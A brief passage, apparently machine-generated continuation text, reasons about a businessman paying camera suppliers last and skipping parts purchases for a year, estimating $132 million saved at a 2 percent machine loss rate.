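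He might also pay for the machines last, since an unpaid camera supplier can only refuse the next order. If he bought no parts or replacements for a year, at a 2 percent loss rate, he would save $132 million and still have almost 16,000 machines, so he would be tempted to do the same the next year.
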